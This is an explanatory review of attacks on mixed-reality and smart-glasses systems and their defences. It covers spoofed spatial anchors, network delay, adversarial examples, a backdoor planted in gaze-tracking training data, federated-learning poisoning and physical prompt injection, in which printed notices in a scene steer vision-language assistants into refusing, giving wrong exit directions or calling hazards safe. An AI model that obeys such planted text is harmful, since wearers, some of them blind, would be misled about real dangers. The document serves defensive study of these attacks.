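Two headsets in one room start with different coordinates, because each measures positions from its own starting point. In *CAESAR* (2026), a mixed reality testbed for search-and-rescue exercises, each headset reconstructs its surroundings and joins a network session. The headsets then use spatial anchors, which are common reference points in the real room, to convert their own coordinates into shared ones. A one-degree error in this conversion makes a virtual object ten metres away appear 17 cm out of place. *CAESAR* lists loss of synchronisation and manipulation of the team's shared view among the weaknesses to be studied.

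Many services keep the shared state in the cloud. *That Doesn't Go There* describes how users read and write this state with a key. The key is evidence of the user's location and consists of camera images, often with motion readings and sometimes with GPS coordinates. To write, a user uploads a key, a virtual object and the object's position. To read, anyone can upload a key from the same place, and the service returns any matching objects.

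The experiments covered three services and gave the attacker only an ordinary user's permissions. Google's Cloud Anchor lets users read and write in a small area, such as a room. Google's Geospatial API covers the outdoor world, using a map built from trusted Street View images. Mapillary, Meta's street-mapping service, builds its map from pictures that the public uploads.

For Cloud Anchor, the researchers pointed a phone at a picture of a place instead of going there. In a remote read, the attacker retrieves a virtual object left at the real place, such as a private note. In a remote write, the attacker leaves a virtual object that a victim later sees at the real place. The table gives results for cases where the real place still looked like the picture.

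| Place | Successful reads | Successful writes |
|---|---|---|
| Office desk | 13 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Bedroom desk | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Bedroom bed | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Garden | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Outdoor barbecue | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Outdoor pool | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Total | 76 of 96 | 56 of 96 |

Reads succeeded more often because a victim who writes an object at the location supplies views from many angles, and the attacker has to match only some of them. The garden had few flat surfaces, which made writing difficult for honest users too. Clutter that appeared in only one of the two views reduced the totals to 56 successful reads and 48 successful writes. When the attacker could also place a marked object in the victim's room, 78 of 96 writes succeeded. These tests used a phone, so the rates for glasses could differ.

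Attacking the Geospatial API required false GPS coordinates as well as a picture. The researchers placed 23 virtual objects around a campus and, under the best conditions, retrieved all of them remotely. They did not try to write to the map, because ordinary users cannot change it.

Mapillary accepted all 15 image sequences that the researchers uploaded with false locations. It also accepted a sequence of edited street pictures and added the fake stop sign in them to its map. Mapillary had no public AR interface, so the researchers built a simple viewer from its open-source software to see how false data could affect an AR user. The viewer displayed a "dig safe" sign beside an underground gas line. The uploads went to the real service, in a test area Mapillary had approved, but the danger to a construction worker was shown only in the researchers' viewer.

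### Why the services trusted their users

None of the three services could verify that a phone was at the location its data indicated. They also had to tolerate imperfect matches between images, because honest users stand in different spots, hold their phones differently and arrive at different times of day. That tolerance also allows a photograph of a screen to pass. The researchers suspect that commercial interests play a part too, since new services want many contributors and checks discourage them.

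They reported the attacks to Google and Meta. Whether either company has since changed how it checks uploads is unclear.

A service can restrict who writes to the map by accepting data only from trusted contributors, or by giving more rights to users with a good record. This would have stopped the false uploads to Mapillary, but it gives up much of the speed and coverage that crowdsourcing provides. It also does not stop attacks that read from the map, such as the one on Google's curated map. And a trusted contributor whose headset has a disturbed pose will unknowingly upload false positions. A digital signature would prove who sent the upload and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the position is right.

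Another defence is to check that the user is really there. A depth camera measures the distance to each point in view, so a picture on a monitor registers as flat. The researchers trained a neural network on matching colour and depth images taken with a HoloLens 2 in 12 places, then tested it in 3 new ones. Recall was about 80% and precision 84%. The check therefore misses about one fake in five, so an attacker who can try repeatedly would soon get past it. It would also reject some honest users, and many phones lack the depth camera it needs.

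Regularly replacing printed codes at the location would require an attacker to visit often, but this defense suits an office better than a city. Human moderators could compare uploads with the real street, but they would have to live nearby and be paid.

Huang and colleagues suggest using cloud anchors to defend against sound attacks, so that virtual objects cannot move abnormally when the IMU fails. This is sensible for a private office map that few people can edit. With an open map, the headset would rely on data from strangers instead of its own sensor.

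### Delay and lost packets in a shared session

A shared scene can also be wrong when all its data are true but some arrive late. If one person moves a virtual object at one metre a second and the updates take a tenth of a second to arrive, the other person sees it 10 cm behind its current position. A steady delay causes fewer problems than a varying one because people and software can adjust to it.

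*Security and Privacy in the Musical Metaverse* (Turchet and Kłosiński, 2026) analyses shared XR spaces in which musicians in different places play together. Delays above 30 milliseconds can seriously impair such a performance. An attacker on the network could delay, drop or reorder packets without ending the session. The musicians would fall out of sync, and each might blame the other's playing. Turchet and Kłosiński warn that such disturbances can be too small to trigger conventional fault detection.

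The study tested no attacks. Its ranking of risks comes from a survey of 14 experts at 13 organisations, all members of the same research project. The experts put disruption of the live stream in the highest category, together with leaks of brain and nerve signals. They were making predictions about systems still in development, which they know well, but they may share the same blind spots.

A little experimental evidence comes from a less demanding task. Sajid, Bukhari and colleagues (2025), in *Just stop doing everything for now!*, had pairs of people in separate rooms assemble virtual shapes with HoloLens 2 headsets. In a pilot with eight participants, they added a small varying delay and dropped fewer than one packet in a hundred. The experience deteriorated so much that they left this attack out of the main study, partly because frustrated participants might not answer questions properly.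 Participants also had no direct way to counter it. The usability ratings do not show the damage clearly, because the session without an attack always came first and suffered from participants' inexperience.

The main study, with 20 participants, used other attacks, which interfered with how people handled virtual objects. Participants often blamed the equipment, themselves or their partners. One participant, whose half-built arrangement had changed, was convinced that their partner had moved the pieces. Although the researchers had told everyone to expect attacks, more than half reported none while an invisible barrier was blocking their selections. About 30% reported an attack when there was none. Users' complaints are therefore an unreliable sign of network tampering, which looks even more like an ordinary bad connection.

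Encryption can hide the contents of packets and reveal changes to them, but anyone who controls part of the route can still delay or discard them. TCP, which carries much of the web's traffic, can add to the delay because it resends lost packets and holds back later ones until the replacement arrives. If a packet takes 15 milliseconds to cross the network, requesting and receiving a replacement adds at least 30 more. The sound then arrives after at least 45 milliseconds, too late for the other musician.

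Turchet and Kłosiński therefore recommend SRTP for the musicians' streams. It protects each packet separately and doesn't wait for missing ones, so a loss causes a brief gap instead of a growing delay. The receiver can use sequence numbers and timestamps to detect packets that are missing, late or out of order, but not to tell whether an attacker or a crowded wireless network is responsible. A buffer can smooth out irregular arrivals, but the delay it adds counts toward the same 30-millisecond limit. The audience's stream can use slower and more robust delivery, since listeners don't have to play in time with what they hear.

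## Adversarial examples, poisoned training data and robust training

The attacks in the previous section fed a headset false measurements, but a model can also fail when its input is almost exactly right. Suppose glasses run an image recogniser on a 224 × 224 colour picture, which consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. For simplicity, suppose the recogniser multiplies each number by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports an exit sign if the total is above zero. Random noise that moves each number up or down by 0.0157, or 4 steps on a 0-to-255 brightness scale, would be hardly visible to a person and typically changes the total by about 0.06, because most of the changes cancel out. If an attacker makes changes of the same size but picks each direction to match the sign of its weight, the picture still looks almost the same to a person, but nothing cancels and the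 total shifts by 23.6.

A real neural network is more complicated than one sum, but it behaves much like one when its input changes very slightly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the model and can calculate whether to raise or lower each number in the input. Open-source models are especially exposed to this, as Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*. A black-box attacker, who has no copy of the model, has to try different inputs and study the answers, or build the adversarial example on a similar model, in which case it may not work on the target.

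### Attacks on cybersickness prediction

VR makes some people feel sick, and research systems try to predict this from eye and head movements so that the software can respond. In *Securing Virtual Reality Experiences*, Kundu, Denton and colleagues (2025) built such a system and then attacked it. Their model sorts the wearer's sickness into four levels, from none to high. At the low and medium levels the software blurs the picture, and at the high level it narrows the field of view.

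They trained three kinds of network on recordings from 27 people. The best, an LSTM (a type of network for sequences), was right 91% of the time. Three standard white-box attacks, prepared using the LSTM itself, reduced its accuracy to 52%, 28% and 16%. Blind guessing among four equally common levels would score 25%, so the strongest attack was steering the model towards wrong answers. When the team prepared the false readings on one of the other two networks instead, the strongest attack still reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 37% or 39%, depending on the network, but the weakest left it at 80% or 89%.

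The attacker must run code on the headset or the cloud server, or intercept the data travelling between them. Someone with that much access might find it easier to switch the protection off. The changes may also have been less subtle than the paper suggests. The correlation between the original and altered readings was only 0.17 to 0.26, where identical readings would give 1. Wearers never look at these readings, though, so subtlety matters only if software is checking them.

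Thirty volunteers rode a virtual roller coaster in an HTC Vive Pro Eye headset and rated their discomfort from 0 to 10. Their average rating was 1.89 without an attack and 4.89 with one.

The proposed defence calculates how much each input, such as pupil position or head rotation, contributed to a prediction. Eye data contributed most to the LSTM's predictions in normal use, but head movement contributed most under the strongest attack. A second classifier was trained to recognise such shifts, and the system discards any readings that this classifier flags. Average discomfort with this defence was 1.91, almost the same as with no attack.

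That is a good result, but the detector was trained and tested on the same three attacks, and Kundu and colleagues warn that it may miss new ones. In offline tests, it was right 87% of the time for the LSTM. At one check a second, that would mean about eight errors a minute, including both missed attacks and false alarms. Participants also saw an alert whenever the system detected an attack, which may have influenced their ratings. The detector ran in the cloud, where the attacker could also be under the threat model.

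### Evidence on other XR models

Direct tests like this one are scarce, and published attacks on headset gesture recognisers are particularly hard to find. *XR-PRISM* (2026), a method for scoring XR risks in healthcare, does however list gesture recognition among the places where machine learning creates new weaknesses.

The best-known early case study, published by Qayyum and colleagues in 2022, describes an imagined virtual conference where avatars copy the participants' expressions and gestures while software translates and transcribes their speech. It covers the models needed to build and animate the avatars and to recognise and synthesise speech, and identifies possible attacks at each stage from data collection onwards. Qayyum and colleagues trained no models and ran no attacks themselves, but they tabulate results from other people's experiments. For example, in two experiments that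 did not use headsets, specially made glasses cut a face recogniser's accuracy from 98.95% to 0%, and printed patches placed near objects cut an object detector's score from 55.4% to 0.05%.

Patches are a more realistic threat to smart glasses than digital changes because the attacker needs no access to the device, but they are harder to make. *AdvScene* (2026) explains that a patch must still work after being printed and filmed, in changing light and from every angle at which someone might approach. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested a printed patch with 540 frames from an iPhone 16 Pro. The attack weakened with distance, as the detector's precision score rose from 60% close to the patch to 85% at nine metres. It also weakened in brighter light. Two defences that find and remove patches worked well on the printed version. A third, which had done well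 on digital images, sometimes mistook people for patches. That error could be worse than the attack in glasses that warn a blind wearer about obstacles.

The evidence for attacks on speech comes from ordinary recognition software. Kapoor and colleagues describe white-box attacks that altered a recording so that the software transcribed it as a phrase the attacker chose, and a later version in which listeners could not hear the difference. If this worked on glasses, the assistant could correctly answer a question the user hadn't asked. However, microphones in a real room also pick up echoes and background noise, so success with a digital recording doesn't establish that the attack would work there.

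### A backdoor in gaze tracking

Data poisoning changes the model itself. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error over all the training examples. If a few examples pair a particular mark with a wrong answer, the model can reduce this error by learning to do the real task and to give that wrong answer when the mark appears.

*SecureGaze* (Du and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on gaze estimation, which many headsets use to work out what the wearer is looking at. Du and colleagues added a white square to some of the training images and labelled those images with a single gaze direction, chosen by the attacker. Four people then followed a marker around the corners of a computer screen, first with a piece of white tape on their faces and then without. With the tape, the model's estimates were on average 1 to 2 degrees from the attacker's direction, wherever the person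 was looking. Without it, they were 10 to 19 degrees away, because the estimates followed the person's eyes again. In separate tests with digital marks, the backdoored models were about as accurate on clean images as a model trained without poisoned data.

The tests used a webcam that filmed the whole face. A headset films the eyes from close up and may never capture a piece of tape on the cheek, so an attacker would need a different trigger. The attacker could still plant it in public datasets or models trained by others, which developers often use because eye-tracking data are expensive to collect.

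Most backdoor detectors were designed for models with a fixed list of answers. For each answer, they search for a small mark that produces it on any image. Gaze models have no such list because a gaze direction can be any angle. *SecureGaze* instead searches for a small change that makes the model give nearly the same direction for every image, whatever that direction is. In a backdoored model, a very small change is enough. The defender then retrains the model on images that carry the suspected trigger but have correct labels.

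Du and colleagues set the alarm threshold two standard deviations below the average measured on ten clean models. If clean models follow a bell curve, about one in 44 would set off a false alarm, but ten models are a small sample for estimating the curve. The defender also needs some images with trustworthy labels. In these experiments, these images made up a tenth of each dataset, or 4,500 images in the smaller dataset.

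### Poisoning when many headsets train one model

Federated learning, which a later section discusses as a privacy measure, lets a headset maker improve a gesture model with its customers' data without collecting that data. Each headset trains a copy of the model and sends back only the changes to its weights. The server averages the changes and distributes the new model. Because the server never receives the training data, it cannot check it for poisoned examples.

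A plain average also gives each participant unlimited influence. If 99 headsets report that a weight should rise by 1 and one reports that it should fall by 200, the average is a fall of about 1. The usual defense is robust aggregation. The server can take the median, here a rise of 1, or discard the highest and lowest tenths of the reports before averaging. It can also cap the size of each report. With a cap of 1, the average would be a rise of 0.98.

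The median fails once more than half of the reports are false, and discarding the highest and lowest tenth fails with fewer false reports. An attacker who can register thousands of fake headsets may submit enough false reports to defeat either method, so the maker also has to verify that each participant is a real device. An attacker can also keep every false report within the normal range and slowly build a backdoor.

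Honest reports can also look suspicious. If 10 wearers in 100 have a tremor and make a gesture differently, a median may ignore them, and the model will keep working poorly for the people who most need it to adapt. Protecting privacy can also make malicious contributions harder to detect. Qayyum and colleagues describe methods that reveal only the combined update to the server, so nobody can study one person's contribution.

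It is unknown how much of this matters for real headsets. *XR-PRISM* calls the poisoning of federated updates "largely unstudied" in healthcare XR. A defence that works on a standard image dataset might do much worse on hand movements, which vary far more from person to person.

### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs by attacking it while it learns. As a formula, it is a min-max problem:

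min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is an input, y the correct answer, δ the change to the input and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and ε is the most that any single input value may change. The inner part finds the worst allowed change, and the outer part chooses weights that keep the loss low under that change.

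For example, a training picture might show an exit sign, with ε, the limit on how far each value in the picture can change, set to 4 brightness steps out of 255. The computer works out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, moves every value slightly in that direction, and pulls back any that have passed the limit. It repeats these steps several times, which might raise the loss from 0.2 to 2.5. It then holds the altered picture fixed, calculates how each weight affects the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The correct answer is still "exit sign". The search starts afresh for the next picture because the new weights have different weak points.

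Each round of the search takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with three rounds plus the final adjustment takes roughly four times as much computing. More rounds do not always help. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that accuracy on visual questions under attack was 27.3% with one round, 30.2% with three and 29.8% with five.

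Adversarial training also makes models worse at ordinary images. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, using CLIP, an image encoder found in many VLMs. Averaged over 16 sets of images, standard CLIP was right on 69.8% of clean images and 0% of attacked ones. A version with adversarial training was right on 56.2% of clean images and 52.8% of attacked ones. A wearer who is never attacked would therefore get about 14 more wrong answers in every hundred.

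Nie and colleagues found that most of the protection came from the first layers of the network, which had learned to ignore fine detail, while changes to deeper layers mainly hurt accuracy. They therefore left CLIP's weights unchanged, put a mild blurring filter in front and added a fixed pattern to the first block. The resulting model scored 67.0% on clean images and 57.2% under attack, and training used 2,000 images instead of 1.28 million. But under a different attack with the same limit, it scored 53.5% against 53.7% for the older method, so its advantage depends on the attack.

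### Making multimodal models robust

Adversarial training is harder to apply to a whole VLM. Malik and colleagues worked with LLaVA, an open-source VLM. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of visual questions under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255.

| Version of LLaVA | Clean pictures | Under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 54.5% | 0% |
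| Standard encoder, then adversarial training | 36.5% | 0% |
| Robust encoder | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust encoder, then adversarial training | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The second row shows the risk of trying to add robustness at the end. Adversarial training on top of a fragile encoder damaged the model and gave no protection. The encoder that worked had already undergone adversarial training on a huge collection of captioned pictures before being attached to the language model. Even the best version lost 19 percentage points under attack.

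Another option, which needs much less computation, is to add random noise to each picture before the model processes it. Malik and colleagues found that this raised the standard model's accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little effect on clean pictures. It still helped when the attacker expected noise and prepared for it, but failed against an attacker who knew everything about the defence and adapted to it fully. Adding noise takes almost no time, so it would suit glasses, but only alongside other defences.

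Protection also depends on correctly estimating how large the attacker's changes can be. Nie and colleagues applied their method to LLaVA and attacked it with changes of up to 16 steps. The model named the right object in 85.3% of captions when its training had allowed for 16 steps, 38.7% when it had allowed for 4, and 21.3% with no defence.

All these experiments used open models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Similar public tests of the models in Google's or Meta's glasses would be far more useful to buyers.

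### Randomized smoothing and its certified radius

An experiment can only show that the attacks someone tried did not work. Randomized smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no change smaller than the certified radius R can alter the winner:

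R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If an attacker changes the input by a total distance d, the winner's position can fall by at most d/σ and the runner-up's can rise by at most d/σ. They meet when 2d/σ equals the original gap between them, and solving for d gives R.

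With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is about 0.64. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the picture. If the change is spread evenly over 150,528 values, each can change by about 0.0017, which is less than half a brightness step. Changing every value by 4 steps, the limit in the adversarial training above, gives a distance of about 6.1, more than nine times R.

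A sticker falls much further outside the radius. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of 1.73, which already exceeds the radius. A sticker that covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5 moves the image a distance of about 43. The model might still give the right answer, but the guarantee no longer applies.

Smoothing is also slow. Kundu and colleagues' cybersickness model takes 1.8 milliseconds per prediction, so processing 1,000 noisy copies one after another would take 1.8 seconds. A VLM would take far longer, and its free-form sentences are hard to count as votes. Increasing the noise level σ widens the guarantee but makes the model less useful, because heavy noise hides small print and distant objects.

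A model may read every word of a printed sign correctly and still make an error by treating the text as true or following it as an instruction. Limits on pixel changes do not address this problem.

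## Text in the surroundings that misdirects an AI assistant

A stranger in a lobby could mislead the AI assistant in a visitor's smart glasses with two kinds of text. The first is false information, such as a fake exit sign, which could fool a person as easily as a model. The second is an instruction, such as a notice telling AI assistants how to answer questions about exits. The notice would only puzzle a sighted person, but a model may follow it, which is a case of prompt injection through the physical scene. The stranger needs no access to the glasses, their software or the network, because the wearer's camera delivers the text to the model.

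### One input for the question and the sign

The weakness comes from the way a VLM combines pictures and words. The image encoder produces a list of numbers for each small patch of the picture. In a typical model, as *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes it, a connecting layer then puts these lists into the same format as the words of the question, and the software joins everything into one sequence:

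input = (v₁, …, vₘ, t₁, …, tₙ)

Each v stands for a patch of the picture and each t for a piece of the typed or spoken question. The language model computes its answer from the whole sequence, so a sentence printed on a wall can affect the answer much as the wearer's own words do. Training can make the model tend to describe text in pictures instead of following it, but no rule in the software enforces this.

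Older computer systems had similar problems and solved them by separating commands from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of telephone networks, which callers could once control by whistling into the phone. The attack stopped working when the networks moved their control signals to a separate channel. Databases have a comparable defence against attackers who type commands into web forms. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models may never have such a defence, because they only predict the next piece of text and make no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

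To strengthen the learned tendency, *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) trains models on examples in which a developer's standing instruction and a user's request either agree or conflict. Some of the requests are shown as pictures of text. The training rewards the model for following the developer when the two conflict. This addresses a somewhat different problem, because the text in those pictures is a genuine request from the user, whereas a stranger's notice has no authority even when it doesn't conflict with the developer's instruction.

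### Six harms and twelve models

Li and colleagues carried out the most direct test for smart glasses, studying six harms. In the three that concern tasks and decisions, the assistant refuses to analyse the scene, gives the wrong direction to an exit, or reports that a hazard such as a staircase is safe. In the three that concern content, it uses offensive language, describes a person negatively, or gives a slanted account of an event on a poster or notice.

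They first added text to 600 digital images, 100 for each harm, and tested 12 models on them. Then they printed the texts, put them up indoors and took more than 200 photographs while wearing Meta glasses. They tested the same 12 models on these photographs, but not the assistant built into the glasses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each attack succeeded. A wrong direction counted as a success only if the model did not attribute it to the text in the scene, presumably because mentioning the text would alert the wearer. *Evil Vizier*, covered in the next section, does include a test on Ray-Ban glasses.

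Li and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 96% for the digital images and 60% in real settings. Distance made the most difference. For the most affected model, Qwen3-VL-235B, success fell from 66.7% at 1 metre to 50% at 2 metres and 28.6% at 2.5 metres. Dim light lowered it by only 7 percentage points and an oblique view by 9. Success against the two Claude models, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not exceed 19% at any distance.

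Distance gives limited protection in practice, because someone who asks about a doorway or a staircase may already be close to it. The next table shows the success rate for each harm on eight of the models, for bright photographs taken within 2 metres.

| Model | Refusal | Wrong direction | Hazard called safe | Negative description | Slanted account | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
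| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 8% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% | 92% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% | 54% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 0% | 23% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 4% | 19% | 0% | 19% | 0% |

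The attack made Claude Sonnet call a hazard safe in 62% of cases, although the model looks fairly safe on average. That failure rate matters more than the average for a blind wearer at the top of a staircase.

The headline figure of 60% is probably an average over all six harms, which would explain why it is lower than the rates of 100%. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, averages 67% across its row in the table and 61% over all photographs taken from the front, including those in dim light or from farther away.

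The individual rates also come from few photographs. Almost all are multiples of 1/26, so each harm was probably tested on about 26 photographs per model. A model with a true rate of 90% would still score 26 out of 26 about one time in 15, and a model with a true rate of 10% would score zero equally often, so small differences between models mean little. The fall in success rate with distance is better supported. Those rates are multiples of 1/42, which suggests that successes fell from 28 to 12 out of 42 photographs.

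The abstract mentions more than 200 environments, but the methods describe more than 200 photographs taken at several distances and angles, so the number of different places is probably much smaller. Neither table for the photographs gives the error rate for the same scenes without the added text, so some of the wrong answers may not have been caused by the attack.

### Conflicting results across tests and newer models

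Li and colleagues found that larger models were generally more vulnerable. This may be because they read small or slanted print better, but reading is only part of the explanation. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* and found that most detected over 80% of the text added to pictures, but several, including GPT-5, then largely ignored it when planning what to do.

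In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes on a table and asked three models to plan, from photographs, how a robot arm should move a piece of fruit to a basket. No robot carried out the plans. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of attempts on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The 5,670 trials included some with a harmless note, which never produced the attacker's result.

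The models also had to explain their plans, and 99.9% of the successful attacks left a mention of the note in the explanation. The success rate is therefore roughly a product:

success rate = share of trials that mention the note × share of those in which the model complies

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and complied in 76.7% of those, or 27% of all trials. Gemini mentioned it more often, in 52.1% of trials, but complied in only 56.4% of those. Qwen had the lowest rates for both, at 24.2% and 20.7%. A more detailed command from the operator did not help prevent the attack. The attack's success rate against Gemini was 41.2% when the command spelled out the sorting rule, compared with 21.3% for the simplest command.

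Qwen's good result contrasts with the glasses study, where different versions of Qwen were among the most affected models. GPT-4o-mini's rate varied even more, from at most 12% at any distance in the glasses study to 55.8% in *Extended to Reality* (2026), which used 216 pictures of an office, a home and a suburban street. In that study, the attacker had a picture of the exact scene beforehand, while Li and colleagues' attacker knew only the type of place. A ranking of models from one test is therefore a poor guide to which glasses to buy.

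The models in these physical tests are also old by late 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports much lower rates for Anthropic's more recent Claude Opus 5. Attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, and in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in a more general test, down from 5.5% for the previous version. However, *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain instructions in document images succeeded at most 18% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while an attack adapted to each model succeeded at least 47% of the time. All these newer tests used digital material, and a printed notice two metres from a pair of glasses could give higher or lower rates.

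### A filter that blurs suspicious text

Li and colleagues built TaCo-Guard, a filter that screens the picture for malicious text before the VLM receives it. Text-recognition software first finds each piece of text. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The filter blurs every piece that scores above 0.7 and sends the resulting picture to the VLM with the wearer's question. In the lobby, it should blur the notice addressed to AI assistants and leave the real exit sign readable.

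The filter cut the attack success rate from 27% to 3%, averaged over all 12 models and six harms. The rate at which Qwen3-VL-235B called a hazard safe fell from 100% to 15%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate fell from 100% to 4%. The highest remaining rate was Claude Sonnet's for calling hazards safe, which fell from 61.5% to 23%. That is still far too high for someone who relies on the glasses to avoid stairs.

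The filter was not tested against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker would look for text that the scorer rates as harmless but the VLM still follows. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction. A scorer that evaluates meaning should work better than a list of phrases, but it is also a language model processing text that the attacker wrote. Anthropic uses a more demanding test for its browser assistant, in which a simulated attacker combines known techniques and gets 100 attempts in each environment. A similar test would be a sensible next step for TaCo-Guard.

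Li and colleagues do not report how much delay the filter adds. The VLM cannot start until the filter has found and scored the text, so the wearer waits longer by the full time this takes. A seven-billion-parameter model would also be a heavy load for a pair of glasses, so the scoring would probably run on a phone or in the cloud.

They expect little effect on normal use because the filter leaves low-scoring text alone, but they give no accuracy figures for ordinary questions. Even a low error rate could annoy wearers. If a wearer's pictures contained 200 pieces of harmless text a day and the filter wrongly blurred 1% of them, the assistant would lose two pieces a day, even if the wearer never encountered an attacker.

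A filter that looks for instructions is also an imperfect way to find dangerous text. It could flag a sign that forbids entry to a building site, which the assistant should take seriously, and miss a false exit sign, which gives no instruction.

### A second defence inside the image encoder

Blurring can remove useful details along with the text, so Li and colleagues also tried a gentler method inside the VLM. The image encoder processes both the original picture and the version that TaCo-Guard has cleaned. For each patch, the software measures how far the two lists of numbers differ. A large difference suggests that the suspicious text affected that patch, and the software moves the original numbers part of the way towards the clean ones:

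new patch = (1 − a) × original patch + a × clean patch

The factor a is between 0 and 1 and depends on the size of the difference. For example, when a is 0.8, the new patch keeps a fifth of the original numbers.

The published results cover two models and one harm, wrong directions. The attack's success rate fell from 34.6% to 7.6% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8% to 0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The second drop probably reflects a changed outcome for a single photograph. TaCo-Guard alone produced the same figures, so there is no evidence yet that the extra step improves protection. It might preserve more of the picture, but Li and colleagues did not measure this.

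The method also depends on the filter's accuracy. If TaCo-Guard overlooks a notice, the notice appears in both pictures and the software finds no difference to correct. The encoder must process two pictures instead of one, and the developer needs access to the model's internals, which most cloud services do not provide. Li and colleagues call both defences prototypes, and they did not test this one against an informed attacker either.

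### Keeping the signs that people need

Removing all text is the surest defence against malicious text. Samarakoon and colleagues compared it with two milder defences on the same robot tasks. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded with each one.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
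| Having the same model check its plan in a separate request | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text in the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences interfered with the task, but the task was sorting plastic fruit, which requires no reading. Glasses that covered all text could not be used to explain a parking sign, translate a menu or identify the medicine in a box for a blind person.

Chang and colleagues tested an image-editing assistant based on GPT-4o with added texts, some misleading and others useful, such as copyright warnings. A filter that removed every embedded instruction reduced the success of the misleading texts to 0%, but the assistant then also followed none of the useful ones.

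Their alternative queries a model three times. The first query lists all the text and symbols in the picture. The second compares the list with the user's request and decides whether the text is a legitimate warning or an attempt to change the task. The third produces the plan. With this method, misleading text succeeded in at most 5.3% of cases for any type of attack, while the assistant followed 81% to 100% of the useful text. In a single demonstration with a robot arm, the method also caught a wet-paint warning that GPT-4o alone had ignored.

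If each of the three requests took about a second, roughly the time to first sound for the laptop model in the first section, the wearer would wait three seconds for directions. That delay may be acceptable for a question about an exit but not for a warning about a step. Copyright notices are also easier to judge than a handwritten sign saying that a lift is out of order, which could be genuine or a prank.

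Context can help with such cases. *CHAI* (2025) reports attacks that misled models for drones and vehicles in up to 93% of attempts. It argues that filtering text works only in very restricted settings, and that a system must decide whether an instruction suits its situation and goals. Self-driving cars, for example, already struggle with workers who direct traffic using hand-held signs. Glasses could apply this idea by checking a claimed exit against a floor plan from the building's owner. This would also catch some false exit signs that contain no instruction.

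David C recommends limiting the damage instead of relying on the model to recognise every attack. One simple rule is to give a model that processes someone's text no more privileges than that person should have. An assistant that has just processed a poster could then describe it, but could not follow its instructions to send a message or buy something. Having the wearer confirm a coffee order has a similar effect. Such limits work well for actions but do little for directions and safety questions, where the answer itself causes the harm.

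### When the wearer and the model have different views

A sighted wearer can sometimes act as a check, by noticing a strange notice and distrusting the answer. This works only if the wearer can see what the model receives. In the Quest 3 headset that Xiu measured, the screenshot included corners that the wearer could not see. If S is the area in the screenshot and H the area visible to the wearer, two regions cause trouble:

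- S \ H, which only the system receives
- H \ S, which only the wearer sees

Xiu demonstrated the consequences in four scenes with GPT-5.4. In a road scene, the user asked which object was most relevant to safety. The model correctly named a stop sign when given a plain photograph. After Xiu placed a virtual panel with an instruction in the region that only the system receives, the model answered "The road intersection" instead. Xiu checked during capture that the panel was not visible through the headset.

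This kind of error does not require an attacker. In a kitchen scene, the model named a stop sign outside the wearer's view as the main safety hazard instead of the knife in front of the wearer. In another scene, the model read the number on a mock credit card that the wearer could not see, which is a privacy risk. In the fourth scene, the wearer could see contact details on an advertising screen, but the model could not find them because they were missing from the screenshot.

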